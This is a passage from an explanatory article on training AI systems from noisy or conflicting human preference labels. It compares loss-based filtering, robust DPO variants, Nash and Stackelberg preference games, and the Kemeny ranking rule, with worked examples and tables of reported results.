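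A small case shows why such a threshold exists. Suppose three candidates remain, the learner has nine questions, and up to three answers may be false. Any useful question separates one candidate from the other two, and the teacher can always give the answer that contradicts only the lone candidate. A candidate is ruled out once four answers contradict it. If that happens to one candidate, at most five answers can contradict the other two, and the teacher can divide these so that neither is contradicted more than three times. At least two candidates therefore survive. The same argument works for longer games, so no questioning strategy can guarantee the right result if a third of the answers may be false.

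A learner that assumes errors are random can tolerate many more of them than a worst-case learner can. Given enough answers, it can learn from a teacher who is wrong 45% of the time, because random errors don't all fall where they do the most harm. The worst-case learner tolerates fewer errors, but its guarantee covers every pattern of them. That guarantee still depends on a limit on the fraction of wrong answers. In *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*, Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1992) specify that both players know the permitted fraction before the game starts, and Bshouty's definitions likewise give the learner the fraction or an upper bound on it.

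### Filtering by training loss

Few projects can afford to ask every question several times. A cheaper approach is to train on the answers at hand and discard the ones that fit badly. The algorithm in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) does this by fitting the reward to whichever fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons the reward can fit best and leaving out the rest.

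Like FA-DPO, this relies on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Suppose eight of ten similar comparisons correctly favour the clearer answer and two are misclicks. All ten affect the same parameters, so early in training the eight outweigh the two and the reward model starts to favour clarity. Once the reward gap reaches 2, each correct label has a loss of 0.13 and each misclick a loss of 2.13. If training goes on long enough, a large network will also memorise the two misclicks from incidental details of the answers, and their loss will fall until a filter can no longer pick them out.

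Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, turned this into a method for training simulated robots from comparisons. Suppose that no correct label has a loss above L. The reward model then gives every true answer a probability of at least e^−L, which leaves at most 1 − e^−L for the false one. A flipped label must therefore have a loss of at least

−ln(1 − e^−L)

which is close to −ln L + L/2 when L is small. For L = 0.1 this comes to 2.35, so any label with a lower loss is safe to keep.

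RIME takes L from the labels it trusted in the previous update. Because the robot keeps producing new behaviour that the reward model has not yet learned to score, RIME then raises the threshold by one to three standard deviations of the losses, with larger increases early in training. It excludes labels whose loss is above the threshold. If a label's loss exceeds 6.9, which means the reward model gives it a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and puts it back into training. Before any feedback arrives, RIME also trains the reward model on a score that rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that the filter doesn't start from random guesses.

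The threshold is guaranteed to separate correct labels from flipped ones only if L is below ln 2 (about 0.69), because at that value a correct label and a flipped one can have the same loss. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the reward model already ranks every correctly labelled pair in the right order.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks with a simulated teacher, flipping 10% to 30% of its labels. Averaged over these rates, RIME pressed a button successfully in 86% of attempts, compared with 50% for PEBBLE, the method it builds on. RIME scored 416 to PEBBLE's 209 with a four-legged robot, and the two were level on one running task. On a walking task with 30% of labels flipped, PEBBLE scored 431 on its own, 483 with only the early training added, 457 with only the filter, and 741 with both, which suggests that the filter needs a sensible reward model to start from.

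RIME also needed more feedback as errors increased. With 30% of labels flipped, it scored 493 on the walking task from 500 comparisons and 741 from 1,000. A simpler filter that discards a fixed share of the worst-fitting labels gave much of the same benefit on some tasks, while label smoothing gave almost none.

Five students with no knowledge of robotics gave 100 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. The 40% may overstate the students' mistakes, because some of them may have wanted a different backflip, much as the Pac-Man teachers approved of other ways to win.

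Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, applied the same approach to right/wrong labels on single actions. The learner trains a classifier to predict the teacher's labels, then ranks the labels in each batch by how well they fit the classifier's predictions. If 30% of labels are wrong, the learner keeps the best-fitting 70% and reverses some of the worst-fitting 30%. The researchers assume that the share of wrong labels is known, that each label is equally likely to be wrong, and that a small set of correct labels is available at the start.

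CANDERE-COACH was tested only with programs as teachers. With 30% of labels wrong, it learned to balance a pole, fetch a key to open a door, and land a spacecraft. With 40% wrong, it still outperformed the methods it was compared with but no longer landed the spacecraft reliably. Without a filter, the learner could balance the pole even with 40% wrong when feedback was unlimited, but it failed when feedback was scarce, so filtering mainly reduced the number of labels needed.

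The method depended heavily on its starting set and on continued training. In the pole task with 30% wrong labels, a classifier was trained on 25 correct labels and then left unchanged. Only about 70% of the labels it kept were correct, which is no better than using no filter. That share rose to about 95% when the classifier went on learning from the labels it kept. When the starting set contained errors, the method coped with 10% or 20% wrong labels but began to fail at 30%.

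### Correct labels that look wrong

A high loss shows that a label disagrees with the current reward model, but the model may be wrong. Suppose 95 of 100 comparisons on tax questions favour the short answer, and the other five come from people with complicated affairs, who rightly prefer the long one. A reward model that hasn't yet learned to recognise the complicated cases might score the short answer 3 points higher. The five labels would then each have a loss of 3.05, which is above the threshold of 2.35, so without the extra tolerance RIME would drop them. If the gap reached 7, RIME would reverse them and treat them as preferences for the short answer. Either way, the reward model loses the examples from which it could have learned the exception.

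The filter can also miss errors when the reward model rates two trajectories about equally, because the correct label and the flipped one then both have a loss of about 0.69. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with uniform flips and with flips concentrated on pairs of trajectories that were similar, that involved very different amounts of force, or that the reward model rated about equally. At an error rate of 10%, RIME did worse with the patterned errors than with the uniform ones in 20 of 24 combinations of task and pattern.

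The damage varied with the task and with which labels were flipped. On a running task with 30% of labels flipped, RIME scored 473 when the flips were uniform and 182 when they fell on the pairs where the reward model's predictions were least certain. With 40% flipped, the scores were 309 and 2. On a walking task with 30% flipped, however, RIME scored higher when the flips fell on the least certain pairs (498) than when they were uniform (363). Each score is an average of five runs, which differed widely.

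Flips on the most uncertain pairs are also harsher than human confusion. A person who can't tell two trajectories apart will still choose the better one about half the time, but the simulated teacher gets every such pair wrong. Real confusion may be fairly harmless when two trajectories are nearly equal, because choosing the wrong one barely distorts the reward. When a small vision-language model served as the teacher in a pole-balancing task, 46% of its comparisons were wrong, mostly between similar images. The learner still did far better than with the same share of uniform flips.

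Li, Kethireddy and Das also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. At least one of the three beat it in 94% of the settings on the running task, 63% on the walking task and 56% with the four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, at least one of the others would still beat RIME in 75% of settings, so only the running task counts clearly against the filter.

### Training for the worst plausible preference

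A learner can also keep every comparison and distrust the reported strength of each preference. Kim, Verma and colleagues do this with a variant of DPO that they call DPO-PRO. For each pair of responses, the learner starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer A to B. It treats as plausible any probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ × q(1 − q)

where the radius ρ sets how far the truth may lie from the estimate. Training then minimises the loss under whichever plausible p is worst for the current policy. If the policy favours A, the worst case is

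p = q − √(ρ × q(1 − q))

and if it favours B, the minus becomes a plus, with p capped at 0 and 1. Because this formula gives the worst case directly, the method costs almost nothing extra to run.

The teacher who chose A four times out of five gives a q of 0.8. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case value of q for a policy that favours A is 0.67. Ordinary DPO would widen the gap between the responses to 1.39, while DPO-PRO would widen it only to 0.72. If q were 0.6, the plausible range would include 0.5 and the safest gap would be zero, leaving the pair as it was in the reference model. With this radius, the same is true of every pair with q between about 0.35 and 0.65.

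If each pair has only one label, q is 0 or 1, the range shrinks to a point, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO, which gives a single misclick full weight. To avoid this, the method needs several votes per pair, probabilities from another model, or labels that engineers have softened by hand.

An earlier method, DrDPO, protects against changes in the whole dataset, including which prompts and responses it contains. Kim, Verma and colleagues consider this too cautious, because engineers control the prompts and responses and only the preferences are in doubt. They compared the methods on a small language model, using preference probabilities from a reward model and mixing in reversed preferences at rates of 0%, 30% and 60%. The table shows how often the trained model's response beat the dataset's preferred response, as judged by a reward model and by another language model.

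| Method | Reward model, 0% | Reward model, 30% | Reward model, 60% | Judge, 0% | Judge, 30% | Judge, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

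At 30% reversed preferences, both DrDPO and ordinary DPO beat every version of DPO-PRO on both measures in the table. This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that DPO-PRO wins at every noise level on the reward-model measures. Robustness also lowered DPO-PRO's scores when the data were clean. With the largest radius, it scored below ordinary DPO by 2.6 points on the reward model's measure and 3.5 on the judge's.

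DPO-PRO did come out ahead at 60%, but at that level the training data favour the response people like less. A response that people prefer 90% of the time appears in the data with a preference of 42%. Every preference in the data then lies between 40% and 60%, so with ρ = 0.1 the plausible range for each pair includes 50%, and the objective favours leaving the reference model unchanged. DPO-PRO probably did better here because it learned less from bad data. Learning less is sensible when feedback can't be trusted, but it doesn't recover what the teachers wanted.

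A second experiment is harder to interpret. A language model wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme that decides which women should receive phone calls from health workers. With clean preferences, ordinary DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, DrDPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% of the preferences reversed, DPO won 45.0%, DrDPO 54.8% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. It would be strange if corrupting the data really improved DPO-PRO by almost 29 points. The results may vary a lot from run to run, and the table gives no margins of error.

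### A separate correction for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, stand between the two families. They keep the Bradley–Terry model for normal judgements and add a correction δ to each comparison:

P(recorded winner preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(gap + δ))

Here the gap is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. A large δ explains away a label that the scores can't explain. Without some restraint the learner could explain away every label, so each unit of correction adds a cost κ, between 0 and 1, to the loss for that comparison. For a given gap the best correction is

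δ = ln(1/κ − 1) − gap

or zero if this is negative. The learner alternates between working out the corrections and improving the reward model.

During training, a comparison that gets a correction pushes on the reward model with a strength of exactly κ, and no label can push harder than that. With κ = 0.5, a flipped label at a gap of 2 pushes with a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.88. For the teacher who chose A four times and B once, the gap settles at 1.95 instead of 1.39, and the estimated chance of choosing A rises from 80% to 87.5%. This is an improvement if the vote for B was a slip, but it exaggerates the difference if A and B really are close.

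One could reasonably call this an error model or not. Bukharin and colleagues let the corrections take any value and give them no probability distribution, but a statistician who assumed that they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, would arrive at the same penalty. The method also assumes that corrections are rare. In the accompanying theorem, the error in the learned rewards vanishes as data accumulate only if wrong labels become an ever smaller share of the total, which excludes a teacher who keeps getting 5% of comparisons wrong.

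The theorem is weaker support for the method than it appears. It assumes a penalty so high that every correction is zero, because each unit of correction adds one unit of penalty but always reduces a comparison's loss by less than one unit. The method is then ordinary Bradley–Terry training. So the theorem shows that a few wrong labels do limited harm, but not that the corrections help.

The experiments are better evidence. Bukharin and colleagues simulated teachers who were often wrong about close pairs, overweighted the end of a clip, or got the most obvious pairs wrong. On three robot tasks, their method beat standard training on average in every setting but one, though the ranges often overlapped. With one set of noisy labels, a hopping robot reached 65% of the score it would have got by training on the true reward, compared with 41% under standard training.

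They also trained Llama-2 7B on real human comparisons. DPO with corrections beat the model from before preference training in 64.1% of dialogue comparisons, and ordinary DPO beat it in 59.9%. On summaries, they won 62.1% and 57.7%. A filtering method that required training the model twice did about as well as DPO with corrections on summaries (62.6%) but worse on dialogue (55.1%). The test used 800 prompts for each task, so a difference of about four points is suggestive but not conclusive.

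The learner applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the datasets contain noisy labels, and another language model agreed less often with the labels that received corrections. But those percentages depend on κ, so they don't measure how often annotators were wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that their method treats data as outliers where the true reward changes abruptly from one case to the next. They count this as a benefit because it improves learning everywhere else, but it would be a loss for the people with complicated tax affairs.

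### The guess inside each method

Each of these methods still makes assumptions about error, because it has at least one parameter that encodes a guess about how much of the feedback is wrong. Guessing too high or too low causes problems.

| Method | Number to choose | If it allows for too little error | If it allows for too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Most lies possible, k | A false answer can win the majority | The learner wastes questions |
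| CANDERE-COACH | Share of wrong labels | Wrong labels stay in | Correct labels drop out |
| RIME | Loss thresholds | Wrong labels stay in | Unusual correct labels drop out or change sides |
| DPO-PRO | Radius ρ | The true preference lies outside the range | The policy hardly moves from the reference model |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Cost κ | Wrong labels push almost at full strength | Weak preferences look strong |

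Supporters can fairly reply that a limit on the number of errors is a weaker assumption than a formula for how they occur. If labels are flipped at random at a rate of 10%, about 100 in 1,000 will be wrong, and a learner that allows for any 150 wrong labels is almost certain to be covered. It is also covered if all 100 errors fall on long answers, a case in which the random model would be badly wrong. This defence works well for the guessing game, where the guarantee depends only on the number of errors.

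This view works less well for filters, which also depend on how the errors are distributed. The errors must be scattered enough for the network to learn the correct general pattern before it memorises them. When errors cluster on one kind of comparison, the network may learn the wrong pattern first, and a filter will then remove the correct labels. CANDERE-COACH goes further and uses the same uniform flip rate as the simplest probabilistic models, though it defines no likelihood for the teacher's errors.

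DPO-PRO implicitly assumes that agreement among annotators is a sign of truth. The plausible range is widest when votes are split and narrows as they converge. If 95% of annotators share the false belief about Sydney, q is 0.95 for the wrong response, and with ρ = 0.1 the range extends down only to 0.88. ρ would have to be about 4.3 for the range to include the possibility that most of them are mistaken. With ρ that large, the learner would also learn nothing from any pair on which fewer than 95% of annotators agree.

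Someone still has to choose the number. Cheng and colleagues kept most of RIME's settings the same across all six tasks, which suggests that the filter doesn't need careful tuning, at least for uniform flips. Bukharin and colleagues chose their settings for the robot tasks by how well the resulting policies scored in the simulator, but a project that learns only from people has no such score. It could use cross-validation, but the held-out comparisons contain the same kinds of mistakes. A few dozen carefully checked labels would be a better guide, and CANDERE-COACH needed about that many to get its filter working.

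## The view that conflicting judgements should be balanced against each other

Worst-case training and filters aim to recover one true preference behind the answers, so they treat a judgement that doesn't fit as a probable mistake. This disadvantages people who want something different. For example, a filter may remove sound judgements from the minority with complicated tax affairs. Other researchers don't assume a single true preference. They think conflicting judgements may all be sound, and that the learner should look for a policy that no other policy beats on average.

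### How consistent people form a cycle

Suppose three teachers rank three answers to a tax question. Answer A is short, B works through an example, and C quotes the official rules.

| Teacher | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Suppose two of three teachers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each teacher's ranking is consistent and nobody has made a mistake. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause use it in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) to compare ways of training language models.

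No reward model can fit these majorities, because no set of scores can produce a lasting cycle. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that a reward function presupposes preferences that are complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (they contain no cycles). Each teacher's preferences meet both conditions here, but the majority preferences contain a cycle. Kaufmann and colleagues consider the assumption of transitivity the decisive disadvantage of models like Bradley–Terry. This example doesn't show how often human comparisons form cycles.

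### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the problem as a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. The learner wants the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible:

best policy = the π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

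A rival can always copy the learner's policy and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than 50%. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy guarantees 50% if policies may choose their answers at random. When the learner and the rival both use such a policy, neither can gain by changing, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, point out that social choice theorists have known this solution since the 1960s as a maximal lottery.

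If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium always gives that answer. For the teacher who chose A four times and B once, it always gives A. A policy that gave A four times in five and B once would win only 44% of comparisons against one that always gave A, even though the mix might seem fairer.

The equilibrium randomises when there is a cycle. Suppose a large group compares the three tax answers, and A beats B by 90:10, B beats C by 60:40 and C beats A by 60:40. A learner that always gave the same answer would lose to a rival that gave the answer that beats it. Dropping the weakest judgement would not settle the matter either, since two are equally weak. The equilibrium gives A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 2/3. Each possible rival then wins exactly half the time:

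- Always A: 1/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 90% + 2/3 × 40% = 50%
- Always B: 1/6 × 10% + 1/6 × 50% + 2/3 × 60% = 50%
- Always C: 1/6 × 60% + 1/6 × 40% + 2/3 × 50% = 50%

A rival that mixes these answers also wins half the time. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. A's win over B is 40 points above an even split and the other two wins are 10 points above it, so C gets four times the probability of A or B. C gets the most because it beats A, whose large win over B makes it the most dangerous rival.

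A group in which everyone has a consistent ranking could not produce these win rates. Each person could agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three percentages would add up to at most 200. Here they add up to 210, so at least a tenth of the group must have cyclic preferences. Those people may be judging different pairs by different qualities, or they may be careless. The equilibrium is the same either way, because it depends only on the win rates.

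A Bradley–Terry model gives a different result. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 130 times in total, C 100 times and B 70 times. Because every pair has the same number of comparisons, the fitted scores follow the order of these totals, and A comes first. The model predicts that A beats B by about 70:30, A beats C by 60:40 and C beats B by 60:40, but the last two are the wrong way round. A policy that only maximises the score always gives A, so it loses 60% of comparisons to a policy that always gives C.

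The Bradley–Terry ranking also depends on which comparisons the dataset contains, as Pásztor and colleagues show for the three consistent rankers. In the 90:60:60 example, B would rank first if the dataset had no A–B comparisons, even though A beats B by 90:10. C would rank first if only the B–C comparisons were missing. Munos and colleagues argue that win rates are less sensitive to this because the probability that people prefer A to B doesn't depend on how often the dataset contains that pair. But if the dataset had no A–B comparisons, their method would also have to estimate that win rate without direct data.

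### Why a uniform flip rate drops out

Random slips affect this game less than one might expect. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, express each preference as a margin, the win rate minus one half. As with the Bradley–Terry model, a uniform flip rate e turns a true win rate P into e + (1 − 2e)P. Subtracting one half gives

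recorded margin = (1 − 2e) × true margin

All the margins shrink by the same factor. A rival that gained nothing against the equilibrium still gains nothing, so the equilibrium doesn't change as long as e is below one half. With a flip rate of 20%, the three win rates in the example become 74%, 56% and 56%. The margins are now 24, 6 and 6 points, and the equilibrium probabilities are still 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Learning the equilibrium doesn't require a value for the flip rate, whereas using the corrected DPO loss does.

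This is a smaller advantage over the Bradley–Terry model than it sounds, because uniform flips don't change the order of the Bradley–Terry scores either if every pair has the same number of comparisons. The flips also make the margins harder to measure. If the margin has to be two standard errors above zero, showing that B beats C takes roughly 100 comparisons at a recorded win rate of 60% and about 280 at 56%.

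The result also requires the flip rate to be the same for every pair. If people never flip their answers on the obvious A–B comparison but flip them 20% of the time on the two closer ones, the margins become 40, 6 and 6 points. The equilibrium probability of C then rises from 67% to 77%.

Even with uniform flips, the exact result fails once engineers add a penalty for leaving the starting model. Munos and colleagues include one because the learned win rates are most accurate for responses like those the starting model produces. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the condition that the penalised equilibrium satisfies. In the notation used for DPO, where λ is the strength of the penalty, it is

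ln(probability of an answer) = ln(its probability in the starting model) + (its win rate against the equilibrium) / λ + a constant

Flips shrink the differences between win rates but leave the penalty unchanged. The learner therefore ends up with the policy that clean data would have given with a penalty of λ / (1 − 2e). Suppose people prefer A to B by 90:10, the starting model produces each half the time, and λ is 0.2. The penalised equilibrium produces A 88% of the time with clean data, but only 77% of the time when 20% of comparisons are flipped. Without a penalty, it would produce A every time in both cases.

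Engineers would need to know e to undo this exactly. But they usually choose λ by trial, and a flip rate of 20% has the same effect as making λ 1.7 times as large. Pásztor and colleagues tried three values of λ, each ten times the last, so a change of that size would have been small compared with the range they searched.

### Training a policy against a rival

Real policies choose among far too many responses for anyone to write out a table of win rates. Munos and colleagues therefore train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. They suggest starting with a language model that can already compare two answers and then training it on human comparisons. Training the policy repeats four steps:

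1. The policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. A rival policy writes another response to the same prompt.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that the first response wins.
4. Training makes the first response more likely if that probability is above one half and less likely if it is below, after allowing for the penalty.

The obvious rival is a copy of the policy itself. But when preferences form a cycle, a policy that mostly gives A can be beaten by shifting to C, one that mostly gives C by shifting to B, and one that mostly gives B by shifting back to A. The average of all the policies along the way can approach the equilibrium while the latest policy keeps circling. Storing every past version of a large language model would be impractical, so engineers need the latest version to be good by itself.

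Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm that uses a blend of the current policy and the starting model as the rival. They prove that the latest policy approaches the penalised equilibrium. The bound on its distance after T steps is 8 / (λ²(T + 1)), so making the penalty ten times weaker can require a hundred times as many steps. The proof assumes that the learner stores a separate probability for every response, which a neural network does not do.

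Chen and colleagues omit the penalty. Each of their updates takes a trial step, calculates the win rates against the trial policy, and uses those rates for the real step, which damps the circling. After an initial period, the remaining error falls by a roughly constant factor per step. Their guarantee requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. A single response that loses to all the others violates this condition, and a language model can produce many such responses.

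*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler method called self-play preference optimisation (SPO). The learner keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent trajectories and compares each new trajectory with all of them. The new trajectory's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins. Because the game is symmetric, one policy can play both sides.

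Swamy and colleagues tested SPO with simulated teachers. In one test, three groups each ranked three options consistently, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the equilibrium for a range of group sizes, while a learner with a reward model typically settled on a single option. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to choose where to walk, and every direction lost to the one just ahead of it. The robot's destination moved in full circles as training continued, so it matched the equilibrium on average over time.

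Swamy and colleagues also flipped comparisons at random, the case that the uniform-flip result covers. SPO did about as well as the reward model on some control tasks and noticeably worse on others. The flips didn't change the target, but they made each measured share of wins less accurate, and SPO had no trained model to average out the noise. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a trained preference model might close the gap, but they didn't test this.

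The first language-model results came from a summarisation task, in which Munos and colleagues had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, judge the summaries. The best version of Nash-MD beat a policy trained on a reward model in 59.8% of comparisons, while plain self-play did so in 48.9%. A policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94.3% of the time but beat the reward-trained policy 14.8% of the time, so the choice of opponent in training matters a great deal. Munos and colleagues warn that these figures don't show which approach is better, because they depend on the quality of two different learned models and the researchers did not tune each method carefully.

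### Answering after seeing the rival's choice

In the preference game, both policies answer at the same time. Pásztor and colleagues let one policy, the Leader, go first, which makes it what economists call a Stackelberg game. The other policy, the Follower, sees the Leader's answer and tries to give a better one. The Leader looks for the answer that does best against the Follower's reply.

In the 90:60:60 example, the Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. Against these replies, B would win only 10% of the time, while A and C would each win 40%, so the Leader opens with A or C. Without a penalty, the Leader never needs to randomise. If one opening is clearly the safest, the same question always gets the same first answer.

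A user who dislikes the first answer can ask for another. Suppose the three groups of teachers are equally large and a user ranks A first. The Nash policy picks an answer at random each time, so the user has a 56% chance of seeing A within two attempts and a 70% chance within three. If the Leader also starts at random but the Follower then improves on each answer in turn, the chances rise to 67% and 100%, because the Follower goes through the cycle without repeating an answer.

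Pásztor and colleagues tested the idea with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They fitted a preference model to HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The table shows how often that preference model favoured the policy in each row over the policy in each column.

| | Starting model | Reward-based policy | Nash-MD | Leader |
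|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based policy | 59.3% | – | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – | 49.7% |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | – |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

The two game methods, the Leader and Nash-MD, performed about equally well, and both clearly beat the reward-based policy. But the judge was the same kind of preference model that the game methods train against, and no people compared the answers, so the results mostly show how well each method scored with that model.

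The Follower has an advantage because it is given a draft before it writes. To test whether any model would benefit from a second attempt, the researchers gave the other policies their own answers to improve. The reward-based policy's second attempt beat its first only 40.3% of the time, and Nash-MD's only 49.3%. The Follower's improvement therefore seems to come from its training and not just from having a second attempt.

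In a larger test, Pásztor and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and compared the results with a published DPO model built on the same model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 judges the answers, and one version of the score corrects for GPT-4's bias towards long answers. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Model | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | IFEval |
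|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

The Stackelberg policies beat DPO only on the length-corrected score. DPO did better on the uncorrected score and at following instructions, and the Follower was worse at following instructions than the starting model. The comparison with DPO is also uneven, because the DPO model learned from stronger models' responses and feedback. The test included no Nash policy, and the comparisons used in training came from a 70-billion-parameter language model. The test shows that the method can work at this size, but not that it handles human disagreement better.

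### Careless votes, lotteries and worst cases

In the preference game, every answer counts as a vote, including careless ones. Annotators who answer at random do little harm, because they pull every win rate towards 50% in the same proportion, just as uniform flips do. Annotators who consistently favour one kind of answer do more harm. Suppose 60% of attentive annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, but a quarter of all annotators skim and always pick the longer answer. The short answer then wins only 45% of comparisons, and the equilibrium is to always give the long one. Likewise, if most annotators believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the equilibrium answer is Sydney.

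These two mistakes are a reason to remove or down-weight careless answers before calculating the win rates. The game can't do that itself, because win rates don't show whether a minority was careless or sincere. Going back to hidden scores wouldn't avoid the mistakes, because a reward model trained on the same comparisons would make them too.

Another objection is that the solution may be a lottery over answers. Pásztor and colleagues consider this undesirable where consistency matters, and few people would want the answer to a tax question to depend on chance. Supporters can reply that, without a penalty, the equilibrium has to randomise only when every answer would lose to some other answer. Munos and colleagues add that a lottery is less sensitive than a reward-trained policy to small changes in the population. In their example, the preferences of three groups of almost equal size form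 a cycle. A reward-trained policy always gives one answer if a certain group is one percentage point smaller than a third of the population, and always gives a different answer if that group is one point larger than a third. The equilibrium probabilities stay within one percentage point of an equal split in both cases.

But this stability doesn't extend to ordinary majorities. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium always gives A, and the 49% never get the answer they want. Cai and Zheng therefore object that Nash policies can be too uniform, since asking one for several answers may produce the same answer each time. They propose a game with more players, which trains a policy to give k useful answers from which the user picks a favourite. At least one of the k answers then beats any rival's single answer with probability at least k / (k + 1), which is two thirds for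 two answers and three quarters for three. They prove that no method can guarantee more in general.

Horwitz and colleagues raise a related objection to averages. Suppose one policy wins 60% of comparisons in every group of users, while another wins 75% among four fifths of users and none among the rest. Both have an average win rate of 60%, so the game treats them as equally good. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. They report better results on safety with no significant loss in the overall win rate.

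Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, question whether the learner should prepare for the worst-case rival. A chatbot's users don't look for the answer most likely to beat the one they got. In the 90:60:60 example, always giving A would win 60% of comparisons against a rival that picked one of the three answers at random, while the equilibrium would win only 50%. The equilibrium also gives B one time in six, although nine people in ten prefer A to B.

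Judging A by its average is a problem because the average depends on which alternatives we count. If the list contained five nearly identical versions of C instead of one, A's average would fall to 49% and each version of C would average 50%. The equilibrium would still give some version of C two thirds of the time. This matters for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways.

The claim to have avoided probabilistic modelling also needs qualifying. Koriyama and Liang explain that researchers usually fit the win rates by passing a neural network's output through the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The preference model is therefore a probabilistic classifier, and it can memorise misclicks like any other. It leaves out the hidden score for each response and any account of what the teacher really wanted. A win rate of 80% may mean that one person in five disagrees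 or that everyone makes a mistake a fifth of the time, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two.

Leaving out the scores also means that more data is needed. A hundred responses need only 99 score differences but have 4,950 separate win rates. A Bradley–Terry model can estimate how A compares with C from their results against B, while a preference model has to rely on what its network has learned from similar pairs. With few comparisons, a preference model may also show false cycles. If three responses are equally good and chance decides each majority, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. Such a cycle does little harm, since any mixture of equally good responses is fine.

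The benefit of using the game depends on how far people's preferences depart from those that hidden scores would produce. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the departure is small, the penalised Nash policy is nearly the same as the one that a suitable reward would produce. They also find that the first step of a natural algorithm for reaching the Nash policy gives approximately the reward-based solution, and that cyclic preferences affect the result from the second step onward.

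## The view that conflicts should be settled by rules and arguments

A win rate measures how many people preferred an answer but not why the others didn't. Suppose one annotator prefers the short answer to a tax question because it says plainly what to do. A second prefers the long answer because the short one leaves out a filing deadline. A third points out that the government abolished that deadline last year. A vote would count the third annotator as one more voice, but in an argument her point defeats the second annotator's objection to the short answer, so the first annotator's choice stands again.

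On this view, a judgement is a tentative conclusion. Other judgements can overrule it, but it holds again if they are later overruled. The learner can also extend a judgement by rule to similar cases, so a teacher who objects to one missing deadline doesn't have to object to each of the others. This would help with sparse feedback as well as with contradictions.

One good argument can also outweigh any number of votes. If every annotator believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, counting their votes will produce the wrong answer. An argument that cites an atlas would correct the mistake, provided someone makes the argument and the rules rank an atlas above memory.

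### The ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements

The simplest rule, which voting theorists call the Kemeny rule, is to keep whichever ranking contradicts the fewest judgements. It doesn't require reasons for those judgements. Suppose teachers have made 20 pairwise comparisons of three responses, A, B and C. Nine favour A over B, six favour B over C, and five favour C over A. These judgements form a cycle, so every ranking contradicts some of them.

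| Ranking | Judgements it contradicts | Probability at a flip rate of 20% | Probability at a flip rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 80% | 50% |
| C, A, B | 6 | 20% | 33% |
| B, C, A | 9 | 0.3% | 10% |
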